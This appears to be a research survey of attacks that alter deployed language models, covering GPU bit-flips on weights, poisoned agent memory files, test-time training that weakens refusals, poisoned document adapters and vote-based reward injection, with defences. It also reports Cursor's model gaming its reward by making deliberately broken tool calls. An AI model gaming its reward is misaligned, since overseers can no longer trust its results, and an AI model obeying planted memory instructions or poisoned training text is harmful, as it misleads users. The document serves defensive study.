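The four 2026 attacks flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. A program with altered page tables can reach other programs' data and then the host computer's memory. GeForge and GDDRHammer work only if the host has turned off its IOMMU, a component that limits what memory a device can reach. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach can also extract a language model's weights, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level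 System Compromise* (2026).

Page table attacks greatly weaken the assumption that a tenant has only partial control of the weights. A tenant who can flip a few bits of a page table may become able to overwrite every weight, and no longer needs to find a weight with a bit stored in a weak memory cell.

Many GPUs have so far shown no flips. GPUHammer found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. GPUThor found none on the A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or newer Ada-generation workstation cards. These GPUs may still be vulnerable. Better methods increased the number of flips found on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, and GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each card where it found no flips.

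### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits alongside the data. On the affected NVIDIA cards, each 16-byte block appears to have one byte of check bits. This lets the GPU correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three flipped bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The GPU then flips that bit too and continues with corrupted data.

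Error-correcting code (ECC) on the A6000 takes up about 6% of memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% in Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer tests. NVIDIA recommends turning it on. ECC should stop an attack like PrisonBreak, which mostly flips single bits in scattered weights, because the GPU would correct each flip separately.

ECC helps less against GPUThor. In four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. Each detected error crashes everything running on the GPU. An attacker could cause about one such crash an hour, which would make the machine unavailable for an estimated 23% of the time.

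They also took control of the host with ECC on, after four days of preparation and an attack that took less than two minutes. The single silent error was enough, even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, some detected errors also worked, because programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped them. The attacker had the GPU to themselves, so this test doesn't directly show that a tenant could alter a neighbour's model with ECC on.

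A company can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and attackers can read it too. Some customers can't turn on ECC because their cloud provider doesn't offer the option, as was the case with the provider that supplied three of the four GPUs in the GPUThor tests.

### Tenant isolation

A Rowhammer attacker needs access to memory close to the victim's. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU's memory so that different customers never share a bank, and its confidential computing mode gives each customer at least one whole GPU. Lin and colleagues conclude that both features prevent one customer from using GPUHammer's method to change another's data, although they didn't test attacks in either setting.

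A provider that reserves a GPU for one customer can't sell its idle time to another. Isolating customers from each other also doesn't protect against a malicious program, such as a compromised software package, that the customer itself runs on the same GPU. A cheaper measure is to make memory placement unpredictable, so that an attacker can't easily get the weights onto weak memory cells. This may slow the GPU or waste memory.

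### Run-time checksums and redundancy

A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger set of data. A server could calculate one from the weights in memory when it loads the model, then repeat the calculation at intervals and look for a mismatch. Unlike a hash of the file on disk, this checks the weights the model is using.

GPUHammer lists checksums as a possible defence but doesn't measure their overhead. Each check has to read every weight, as does generating a token for a single user. Checking after every token would therefore roughly double the number of weight reads. Checking once a minute would add little overhead, but customers might receive altered answers for up to a minute.

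A checksum that only adds up the stored codes can miss an attack. An attacker could flip a bit from 0 to 1 in one weight and the bit in the same position from 1 to 0 in another, and the total would stay the same. A cryptographic hash would catch this but takes more computation. Neither would be reliable against an attacker who controls the host and can change the checking program, which is one argument for trusted hardware.

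A server could instead keep two copies of the weights and compare them, or three copies and take the majority value of each bit. This doubles or triples the memory the weights need. Protecting only the most sensitive weights would take less memory, but attackers can target other weights. When Guo and colleagues protected Qwen's final layer, TFL still succeeded, but it needed 17 flips instead of three in the 8-bit model and five instead of four in the 16-bit model. Almalky and colleagues also found that when they protected the weights their attack had chosen, the attack needed more flips but still worked.

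Limiting weights to their normal range is another low-overhead defense. Before each answer, Coalson and colleagues reset any weight outside its layer's original minimum and maximum, which cut PrisonBreak's average attack success rate on three models from 87% to 10%. An adaptive attacker who chose flips that kept weights within the range raised it to 70%.

The company could also reload the model from a clean file every night, whether or not anyone has noticed a flip. An attacker who still shares the GPU could repeat the attack the next day, and would already know which bits to flip.

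## When does text supplied at inference change the weights?

If a system trains on the text it receives, anyone who can get text into it may be able to change its weights. They don't have to run a program on the same machine as the model, as a tenant who flips bits does. Most systems that take in outside text only give it to the model as input, which doesn't change the weights.

### Prompts, notes and parameters

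Text supplied at inference changes the weights only if the system converts it into parameters. The weights stay the same if the system puts the text into the prompt or saves it in a memory that the model reads again later.

Many assistants search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and paste them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared several attacks that each plant one document in the collection to make a model give a wrong answer. Across eight models from four vendors, the most effective attack depended strongly on the model. None of the attacks changed the weights, so a question that doesn't retrieve the planted document gets the same answer as before.

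Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) often keep notes between sessions. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a startup that shares its name with DeepSeek's memory design, describes notes, wikis and similar files as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the plain-text memory files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The instructions could affect both the current session and later ones, though success varied a lot between models and between the attacker's goals. Getting the instructions into the files was harder, because in early attempts outside text did not easily get an agent to overwrite its own memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that a single poisoned observation could influence later sessions, again with large differences between memory systems.

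Removing the text is a better test of whether it changed the weights than measuring how long its effect lasts, because a poisoned note can last for months, just as a weight change can. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, distinguish changes to the text a model is given, C, from changes to its parameters, θ. An agent that only writes notes starts every session with the same θ, so it loses what it learned from the notes if someone deletes them. If the system has trained on the notes, part of their effect survives the deletion. *Cortex* (2026) defines memory consolidation by whether what was learned survives the removal of the text.

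Some systems both store text and change weights. Engram gave a model a fixed set of notes and trained it to use them better, which raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. Its founders also want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Quartz (2026) reports that Engram has early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. A company that buys "memory" for its assistant therefore needs to find out whether the product stores text, changes weights, or does both.

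### Inspecting and deleting

Someone who suspects that a system has taken in malicious text will want to find it and remove it. How they can do this depends on where the system has put it:

| | Text in the prompt | Text in memory | Text turned into parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the influence | The current conversation | A file or database | An adapter or altered weights |
| How to inspect it | Read the prompt | Read the entries | Test the model or analyse its weights |
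| How to remove it | Leave the passage out | Delete the entry and any copies | Discard the adapter, restore an earlier version, or retrain without the text |

Xu and colleagues argue that external entries have important advantages for defenders, who can inspect, filter or delete them without changing weights that other people use. Poisoned weights may be harder to inspect and reverse, and can affect more people. But they don't conclude that text memory is safer overall, because outside text often has a direct route into an agent's memory, whereas it can reach the weights only if the system can train on it. Their comparison is an argument about possible attack routes, and they didn't run an experiment to measure which kind of memory is safer.

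Someone who can read a memory entry may still not recognise it as malicious. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies poisoned memories that outlive the document they came from, and states that it did not systematically test deletion, correction or user review as defences. The advantages of text memory are plausible, but there is little evidence that people can use them successfully.

Xu and colleagues also give a simple model of how the risk accumulates. Suppose each contact with outside content has a probability p of leaving a poisoned entry that the system may use again. The probability of at least one such entry after N contacts is

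1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a thousand, the probability reaches 63% after a thousand contacts. The formula assumes that contacts are independent and that nobody detects or deletes anything, so it overstates the risk for a well-run store of notes. It also applies to weight updates that a system keeps, where deletion is less likely to reduce the risk.

A company can easily discard a whole adapter, but removing one document's influence from it is harder because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. To remove the third of eleven documents, the company would have to restore the adapter from after the second update and repeat the last eight, which is possible only if it has kept that version and the later documents. Xu and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of training text came from, saving earlier versions, blocking updates that make the model perform worse,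 and keeping updates in separate adapters that the company can switch off. They describe these measures as requirements, not guarantees.

### One update, step by step

In the earlier notation, test-time training replaces a model's weights θ with θ′ = T(θ, D; λ). The simplest version uses the text of the user's request as the data D.

The system first measures how well the model predicts that text. At each position t, the model gives a probability for the token that actually comes next, and the loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

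L(x; θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 1.6 if the model gave it 0.2.

The system then calculates the gradient of the loss and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(x; θ)

Here η sets the step size. Many systems update only a LoRA adapter. The model answers with the new weights θ′, and the system then either restores θ or keeps θ′ as the starting point for the next update.

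Researchers use such updates to improve performance on long documents, hard reasoning problems and tasks with only a few examples. But the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true or whether the model should refuse requests like it. Any change in the model's safety is a side effect of fitting the text, and an attacker who chooses the text has some influence over that change.

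### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli and colleagues tested updates that the system resets after each answer, on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 50 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each. ASR@10 is the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful. Their three threat models differ in what the system trains on:

- **Self-supervised:** the system trains on the request itself and nothing else.
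- **Few-shot:** the attacker also supplies a few other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer.
- **Generation-phase:** the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer to the request itself. This is a simpler stand-in for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards while it is in use.

With LoRA updates, average ASR@10 was 95% in the few-shot setting and 93% in the generation-phase setting. Training on the unaltered request alone raised it from 4% to 17%. The table gives results for six of the models. Each figure is the highest from the four lengths of training that Antonelli and colleagues tried. The updates changed all the weights in the first three models and only an adapter in the other three.

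| Model | No update | Self-supervised | Few-shot | Generation-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 18% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 18% | 96% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 24% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |

The few-shot and generation-phase results are too large to be due to chance. The attacker also had to do very little. In the few-shot setting, a single example was enough to substantially weaken most of the models.

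The self-supervised results are much less certain. A single request changes the score by two percentage points, and taking the highest of four noisy results exaggerates the increase. In Gemma, three of the four training lengths lowered ASR@10. In Llama 3 8B, three of the four raised it to at least 20%, which is better evidence that training on a harmful request can weaken refusal by itself. ASR@10 barely changed in the two largest models, though Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for them.

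Updates also made ordinary prompt attacks more effective. A strong prompt attack on Llama 3 8B had an ASR@10 of 68% without any update. Few-shot updates raised this to nearly 100%, and also raised the ASR@10 of plain requests from 2% to nearly 100%.

No company offered a dedicated test-time training service when Antonelli and colleagues did this work, so they used Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning models. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached an ASR@10 of 100% in the few-shot setting and 98% in the generation-phase setting. The attack cost less than two dollars. Training on the request alone had no effect on either model they tested on Tinker, and the other attacks failed when the training was very short.

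Tinker lets its customers choose the training settings, so the attack may be easier there than on a real test-time training service. The provider of such a service would probably choose λ itself, with the aim of improving answers. The results show that a commercial service will carry out these updates, but not how often an attack would succeed when the attacker can't influence the settings.

Training on so little text can also break a model. Some of the updated models repeated the opening words they had learned, echoed the request or produced gibberish. A language model judged the answers and often classified the broken ones as harmful because they began with an offer to help. To measure this error, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers to 300 that humans had labelled. The judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

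Antonelli and colleagues describe this as overestimating attack success by up to 13 percentage points. That figure is the fall in the judge's accuracy, which depends on how many broken answers the test contained, so the overestimate in a real experiment could be smaller or larger. They corrected for it by having a second judge check whether each answer was valid, which brought accuracy on the extended test to 92%. All their reported success rates count only answers that are both valid and harmful.

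### Updates that last for a session

In the running example, the company keeps its weight updates until the session ends. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, with an ordinary chat user as the attacker. After answering each message, the service takes one training step on the text of that message, but never on its own answers. Each step changes an adapter that the service keeps for the rest of the session. The attacker knows that the service adapts during a session but not how, and can only send messages and read the replies.

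Each attack consisted of twelve messages on one topic, starting with a harmless request and ending with a harmful one. The service trained on the first eleven and then answered the twelfth, so it never trained on the request the attacker wanted answered.

A gradually escalating conversation can weaken a model's refusals even when its weights never change. To find out what the weight updates added, Feng and colleagues ran every sequence of messages twice with the same sampling settings, once with updates on and once with updates off. The model's replies could differ between the two runs, so the comparison measures the total effect of turning updates on, including any effect through earlier replies.

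The experiment used 100 sequences on four models. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one answer. "Best of ten" counts a success if any of ten sampled answers was harmful.

| Model | Greedy, updates off | Greedy, updates on | Best of ten, updates off | Best of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
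| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Weight updates raised the attack success rate on average by 13.00 percentage points with greedy answers and 22.25 points with the best of ten answers. The two models that best resisted the conversation with fixed weights had the largest best-of-ten increases.

Most of the increase depended on training on harmful text about the attacker's own topic. Feng and colleagues tested this by having the model answer the same attack messages while the service trained instead on harmless text about the same topic, harmful text about a different topic, or harmless text about unrelated topics. With every replacement, the greedy success rate stayed within 8 points of the rate without updates, and the best-of-ten rate stayed within 11.

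This is consistent with Antonelli and colleagues' finding that training on an unaltered request can weaken refusal. The unaltered request in their tests was itself harmful, so the system was also training on harmful text about the right topic. Neither result is evidence that a user who asks about spreadsheets will accidentally remove a model's safeguards.

Feng and colleagues also separated the effect of the adapter from that of the conversation, using Qwen3-8B. When they sent only the final request, greedy success was 1% with the original weights and 8% with the adapter. When they included the earlier conversation, it was 59% with the original weights and 73% with the adapter, so the conversation evidently accounted for most of the increase. However, the adapter also weakened the safeguards by itself, since it raised success from 5% to 35% with ten attempts and no conversation.

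The damage was also narrow. The adapters succeeded on only 2.1% of the final requests from the other 99 sessions, so an attacker who poisons an adapter this way gets help with one request rather than a model that will answer anything.

### Why it matters that updates persist

When a system resets its weights after each answer, malicious training text has to arrive with the request it is meant to affect. The provider can examine the two together. When updates persist, the text can arrive much earlier, and its effect can build up over many small changes. Feng and colleagues approximate the combined effect on the probability of a harmful answer y as

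log p_after(y) − log p_before(y) ≈ Σ Δφ_t · ∇log p(y)

Here Δφ_t is the change to the adapter at turn t, and ∇log p(y) is the direction that would most increase the probability of y. Each update contributes according to how far it moves the adapter in that direction. If each of eleven updates added only 0.2 to log p(y), the total would be 2.2, which makes y about nine times as likely. A provider who looked at any one of these updates might see nothing alarming. The formula is accurate only while the changes are small, but it explains why messages on a single topic work better than unrelated ones, whose contributions may cancel.

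The attack depends only partly on this slow build-up. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the first eleven messages, the attack became less successful both with and without updates, but the updates still raised the best-of-ten rate by 16 to 26 points.

Persistence also means that one person's text can affect another person's answers. In both papers, the attacker writes the text that the system trains on and also makes the harmful request. The company in the running example trains on web pages its assistant retrieves, so a page the assistant reads early in a session could influence what it tells an innocent user an hour later. Neither paper tested this. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the effects stayed close to the topic of the training text, so the page's author would probably have to guess what the user would ask about.

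Feng and colleagues' service deletes the adapter when the session ends, which limits the harm. An attacker could do harm for longer if a service kept the adapter for the user's next visit, and could harm more people if coworkers shared it.

### Screening messages and measuring perplexity

A provider can check text before training on it, check the weights afterwards, or do both. Feng and colleagues tried one safeguard of each kind.

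Feng and colleagues screened the text with Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It checked the first eleven messages one at a time, and the service ended the session at the first one Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, on average around the sixth or seventh message. The researchers don't report how many of ordinary users' harmless sessions the screening would have ended.

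The attack messages weren't written to evade a screen, and an attacker could try to be less explicit. Feng and colleagues tested two existing multi-turn attacks that avoid openly harmful requests until the end. Updates gave neither attack a consistent advantage. Turning updates on changed one attack's best-of-ten success by between -16 and +4 points, depending on the model, and the other's by at most 2.5 points. Text harmful enough to train the model in the wrong direction may therefore also be harmful enough for a screen to detect. An attacker who designed messages specifically to train the model this way without being detected might still succeed.

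The check on the weights came from Antonelli and colleagues. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, and is the exponential of the average loss per token. Their detector uses 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer, which the provider keeps secret. If an update makes the model more willing to comply, these openings should become less surprising. The detector measures the fall in perplexity, D, for each pair and calculates

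d = (mean of D) / (standard deviation of D)

It flags the update if d exceeds a threshold set for that model. The provider needs only the old and new weights, not the user's data.

In tests on four models, the detector caught every few-shot attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. Antonelli and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about the detector could probably evade it. Feng and colleagues applied it to 100 attack sessions on Qwen3-8B in which the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. It flagged none of them, although 73 of the attacks succeeded.

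Neither choosing a new threshold nor running the detector after every message helped. Running it after every message flagged 80% of the attack sessions but also 81% of the harmless ones. A higher threshold flagged no sessions.

The detector probably worked in May because the few-shot attack trains the model on the openings of compliant answers, which makes such openings more likely for harmful questions in general. The chat attack trains only on what the user writes, and its effect is mostly limited to one topic. Perplexity fell on average across the 100 reference questions, but the fall was small compared with how much it varied from question to question, so d stayed low.

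A provider could instead check the session's own topic. For example, it could have the base model answer the same request after the same conversation, and look for cases where the base model refuses but the adapted model doesn't. This would roughly double the computation per answer, and it would miss attacks where the conversation alone is enough to make the base model comply. Neither paper tests this check.

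Screening looks like the more promising of the two safeguards, but only for text similar to the short user messages that Feng and colleagues tested. The company in the running example would also have to screen long documents and web pages, where hundreds of harmless sentences may surround a few harmful ones.

### Turning a document into an adapter

A system can also turn text into weights without training on it at inference. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) does this with a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for the language model. The language model processes a document once, and the hypernetwork converts the activations from each layer into a small LoRA adapter. After the server attaches the adapter, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

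The hypernetwork learns to do this in advance, from a large number of documents. For each document c and question x, its training compares two versions of the model. One has the document in its prompt, and the other has only the adapter H(c). The training reduces the difference between their answers y:

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two versions give every answer the same probability, so the ideal adapter would have exactly the same effect as the document.

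On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with an adapter made from the text scored 82.5% as high as it did with the text in its prompt. Making the adapter took less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for methods that train a new adapter for each document. The adapter could also store a four-digit number hidden in a document of 40,000 tokens, five times as long as the model can normally read.

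Other groups are developing the idea quickly. *SHINE* and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) also produce adapters in a single pass, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* still answers less accurately than a model that can read the full text. *Internalizer* (2026) scaled the method to a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and documents of up to 4,096 tokens, but has not yet tested it on practical tasks. *vSFT* (2026) uses a similar network to let an agent update its weights in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments.

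No published work seems to have tested what happens when an attacker writes the document, so the risk from poisoned documents is an inference from how these systems work. The nearest safety research, *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), uses hypernetworks to make adapters that enforce chosen safety policies. Antonelli and colleagues' results don't settle whether the risk is real either, because a hypernetwork takes no gradient step on the document.

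The main reason to expect a problem is that the adapter is trained to reproduce the effect of having the document in the prompt. If a false document would mislead the model in the prompt, an adapter that reproduces its effect faithfully should mislead the model too. Instructions may also still work after being converted into an adapter. In one experiment, Charakorn and colleagues turned a question into an adapter and gave the model only the document that the question was about. The model's replies contained much more of the correct answer than they did without the adapter, even though the hypernetwork had learned from documents, not questions. The replies were long and rambling, so this is weak evidence that an attacker could use an adapter to give precise orders.

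Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that their hypernetwork may produce adapters that treat every later question as related to the document. If so, a poisoned document could affect answers on other subjects, whereas the effects in Feng and colleagues' chat sessions were narrow. But an attack that depends on exact wording might fail, because the adapter loses some of the document's detail. An attacker who can't see the adapter would also find it hard to correct a failed attempt.

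Removing a bad passage could be easier than after ordinary training. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into pieces, makes an adapter for each piece separately, and joins them so that their contributions add up:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

If the company recorded which term came from which passage, it could delete one term without changing the others, though someone would still have to work out which passage was responsible. The system can answer later questions without the document in the prompt, so a filter that reads only those prompts would miss anything malicious in the document. The company would have to screen the document before converting it and keep the original for as long as it used the adapter.

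## What can an attacker do by influencing rewards?

Some systems learn from scores instead of from the text they receive. The model writes several answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An attacker who influences those scores (reward injection) can change the weights without writing anything for the model to imitate.

### The reward update

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes K answers to a prompt x, and answer y_k gets reward r_k. If r̄ is the average reward, a simple update is

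θ′ = θ + (η/K) Σ (r_k − r̄) ∇log p_θ(y_k | x)

Answers with above-average reward become more likely, and the others become less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of the models behind ChatGPT in much the same way.

The formula limits an attacker in two ways. The update can directly reinforce only answers that the model produces. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the weights don't change.

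The reward can come from several places, and each gives outsiders a different kind of influence:

| Source of the reward | How it works | What an outsider might influence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The system rewards the most common of the model's own answers | The prompts |
| User votes | Users rate the answers | Their own prompts and ratings |
| Grading program | A program supplied by a customer checks each answer | The program, if the attacker is that customer |
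| Learned reward model | A second model, trained on human preferences, predicts a score | Some of those preferences |
| Environment | The system measures what happens next, such as whether a user keeps the code | Their own behaviour after the answer |

An attacker may not need to tamper with the reward scores. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisoned only the prompts and still planted backdoors in models trained with a rule-based grader.

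### A majority vote over eight answers

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards answers that match the majority vote, so that nobody has to supply correct answers. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The system gives a reward of 1 to each answer of 12 and 0 to the rest. Each 12 is then 0.375 above the average reward of 0.625, and each other answer is 0.625 below it, so the update makes 12 more likely.

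If the correct answer is 15, the update has made the model worse. In later votes, more of the eight answers will probably be 12, until all eight agree and learning on that problem stops.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, for questions with two possible answers, taking more samples makes the majority vote more stable but can't correct a model that is usually wrong. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time, a vote of nine samples is wrong 73% of the time, and a vote of 65 is wrong about 95% of the time.

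In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three small models trained on majority votes. The models learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems from scratch and got worse at 21.6%. Most of the damage was in weaker models. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 54% of the problems. Its overall score still rose from 44% to 52% because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got worse at under 1% of the problems.

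### Harmful prompts mixed with mathematics

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested the effect of including harmful requests among the prompts. They trained five small models on a set of competition mathematics problems, adding 60 harmful prompts for every 100 problems. The attacker therefore supplied 37.5% of all the prompts, which is a large share for one person on a busy service. The attacker could influence the vote only through these prompts.

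The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, measured on harmful prompts held out from the same collection as the training prompts. Other researchers had tuned the prompts in the third collection to defeat Llama 3 8B.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Prompts tuned against Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
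| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the update amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. When a model mostly refuses, refusals win the vote and the update makes it refuse more. Harmful answers should win if the model mostly complies.

Models that mostly refused at the start usually became safer. There is much weaker evidence that mostly compliant models became less safe. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in only one of the three cases where the model mostly complied at the start. It barely changed in Llama 3 8B and fell to zero in the smallest Qwen model.

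The way the system counts votes could explain this. It uses the end of each answer as the vote, which makes sense for mathematics. But refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If three of eight answers are refusals with the same ending and the other five are harmful answers with different endings, the refusals win because each harmful ending gets only one vote. Khattar and colleagues say harmful behaviour grew less than refusal did because the endings of harmful answers vary. This variety may also be why the smallest Qwen model became safe.

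Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The paper reports two attack success rates for the untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the third collection, 18% in one table and 0% in another.

Adding harmful prompts also made the models worse at mathematics. In all 15 combinations, accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on mathematics alone, and in eight it was lower than before any training. Training on mathematics alone raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 22% to 31.5%, but with harmful prompts added, it reached only 18–22%. Some models began to reuse stock phrases regardless of the question. An attacker who only wanted to make the service less useful could therefore succeed even if the attack also made it safer.

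Harmless prompts weakened safeguards more than harmful ones did. When Khattar and colleagues added ordinary instructions instead of harmful prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakV-28k rose by 2 to 16 percentage points in all five models. They think rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to comply in general. Training on mathematics alone had little effect on ASR, apart from one large decrease.

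The most effective attack put a harmful request and a math problem in the same prompt. The system could then extract a number from the answer and reward the whole answer, including the harmful part. The attack success rate (ASR) against Llama 3 8B on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and the model's math accuracy fell to 3.3%. But when the attacker used harmful requests from another collection, the same model's ASR rose for the first 100 training steps and then returned to normal.

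Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number. In the smallest Qwen model, the filter prevented the effects of separate harmful prompts, but the combined prompts got past it because their answers contained a number.

### One user with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can send prompts and vote on replies, the same access an ordinary user has. The attacker wants the model to repeat a false statement to other people. Because they can't write the model's answers, they phrase requests so that the model makes the false statement in some replies and a true one in others, then upvote the false replies and downvote the true ones.

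The mixture matters because the attacker can't upvote a false statement that never appears, and votes can't increase the likelihood of one that always appears. Getting a mixture was easy. GPT-5 produced the attacker's content in 43% of replies, and two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr, did so in 47% and 68%.

Hillel and colleagues then simulated the provider's training. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, uses individual upvotes and downvotes.

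The original model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. After training, the rate rose to 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider who checked only those would probably miss the attack.

Random guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the 51% means that the model had become unsure rather than adopted the false belief. The model also mostly did not repeat the false statements when it answered freely. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, its free answers about the invented animal and the financial news went back to what it had said before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of free answers contained the false content.

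Insecure code was easier to plant. With the original 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's free-form solutions left out a security check on internet connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour the model already has than to teach it a new fact. This fits the earlier finding that very small updates work well when they amplify existing skills.

The attack also seems to work when poisoned examples are a small share of the feedback. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false statement 73% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't counteract the attack.

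Results were much weaker with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers. The model chose the false statement about the animal 11% of the time and produced it in 5% of free answers. The paper calls these results comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects with DPO. When 10% of the training pairs were poisoned, the attack success rate was 30% in a Pythia model and 7% in a Qwen model.

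In the simulation, as in a real service, the provider collects votes from strangers and periodically trains on them. But a real provider may also combine votes with other rewards, limit how much any one account counts, or discard suspicious feedback. Hillel and colleagues say they couldn't evaluate such safeguards. The company in the running example is closer to the simulation, because it trains an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model directly on users' ratings. If it gets 2,000 ratings a week, an attacker would need to cast about 200 of them to match the main experiments.

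### Votes act later and may affect everyone

Unlike a session update, a vote has no effect until the provider next trains on it, and the new weights may then go to every customer.

This delay gives the provider time to look for groups of similar votes and test the new weights before releasing them. It also makes the attack harder to adjust, because the attacker has to wait for the next release to see whether it worked. But the attacker doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. If the provider closes a suspicious account but keeps its votes, those votes will still influence the next update.

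How long the provider has depends on how often it updates. Among these examples, the coding tool Cursor has the fastest published schedule (it is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, or about 34 times a week, compared with once a week in the running example.

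In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it. Users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. In a comparison on live users, the method made edits 2.3% more likely to remain in the code and made dissatisfied replies 3.1% less likely.

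Cursor's model also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward, without any attacker. The system originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

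One user would have trouble supplying as large a share of Cursor's data as the attacker supplied in *LLM Hypnosis*. An attacker's 200 interactions of 10,000 tokens each would make up less than 0.2% of the several billion tokens Cursor collects per cycle. The lowest share that Hillel and colleagues tested was about 1%, and they used a different training method, so their results don't show whether such an attack would work on Cursor. An attacker with many accounts could supply a larger share.

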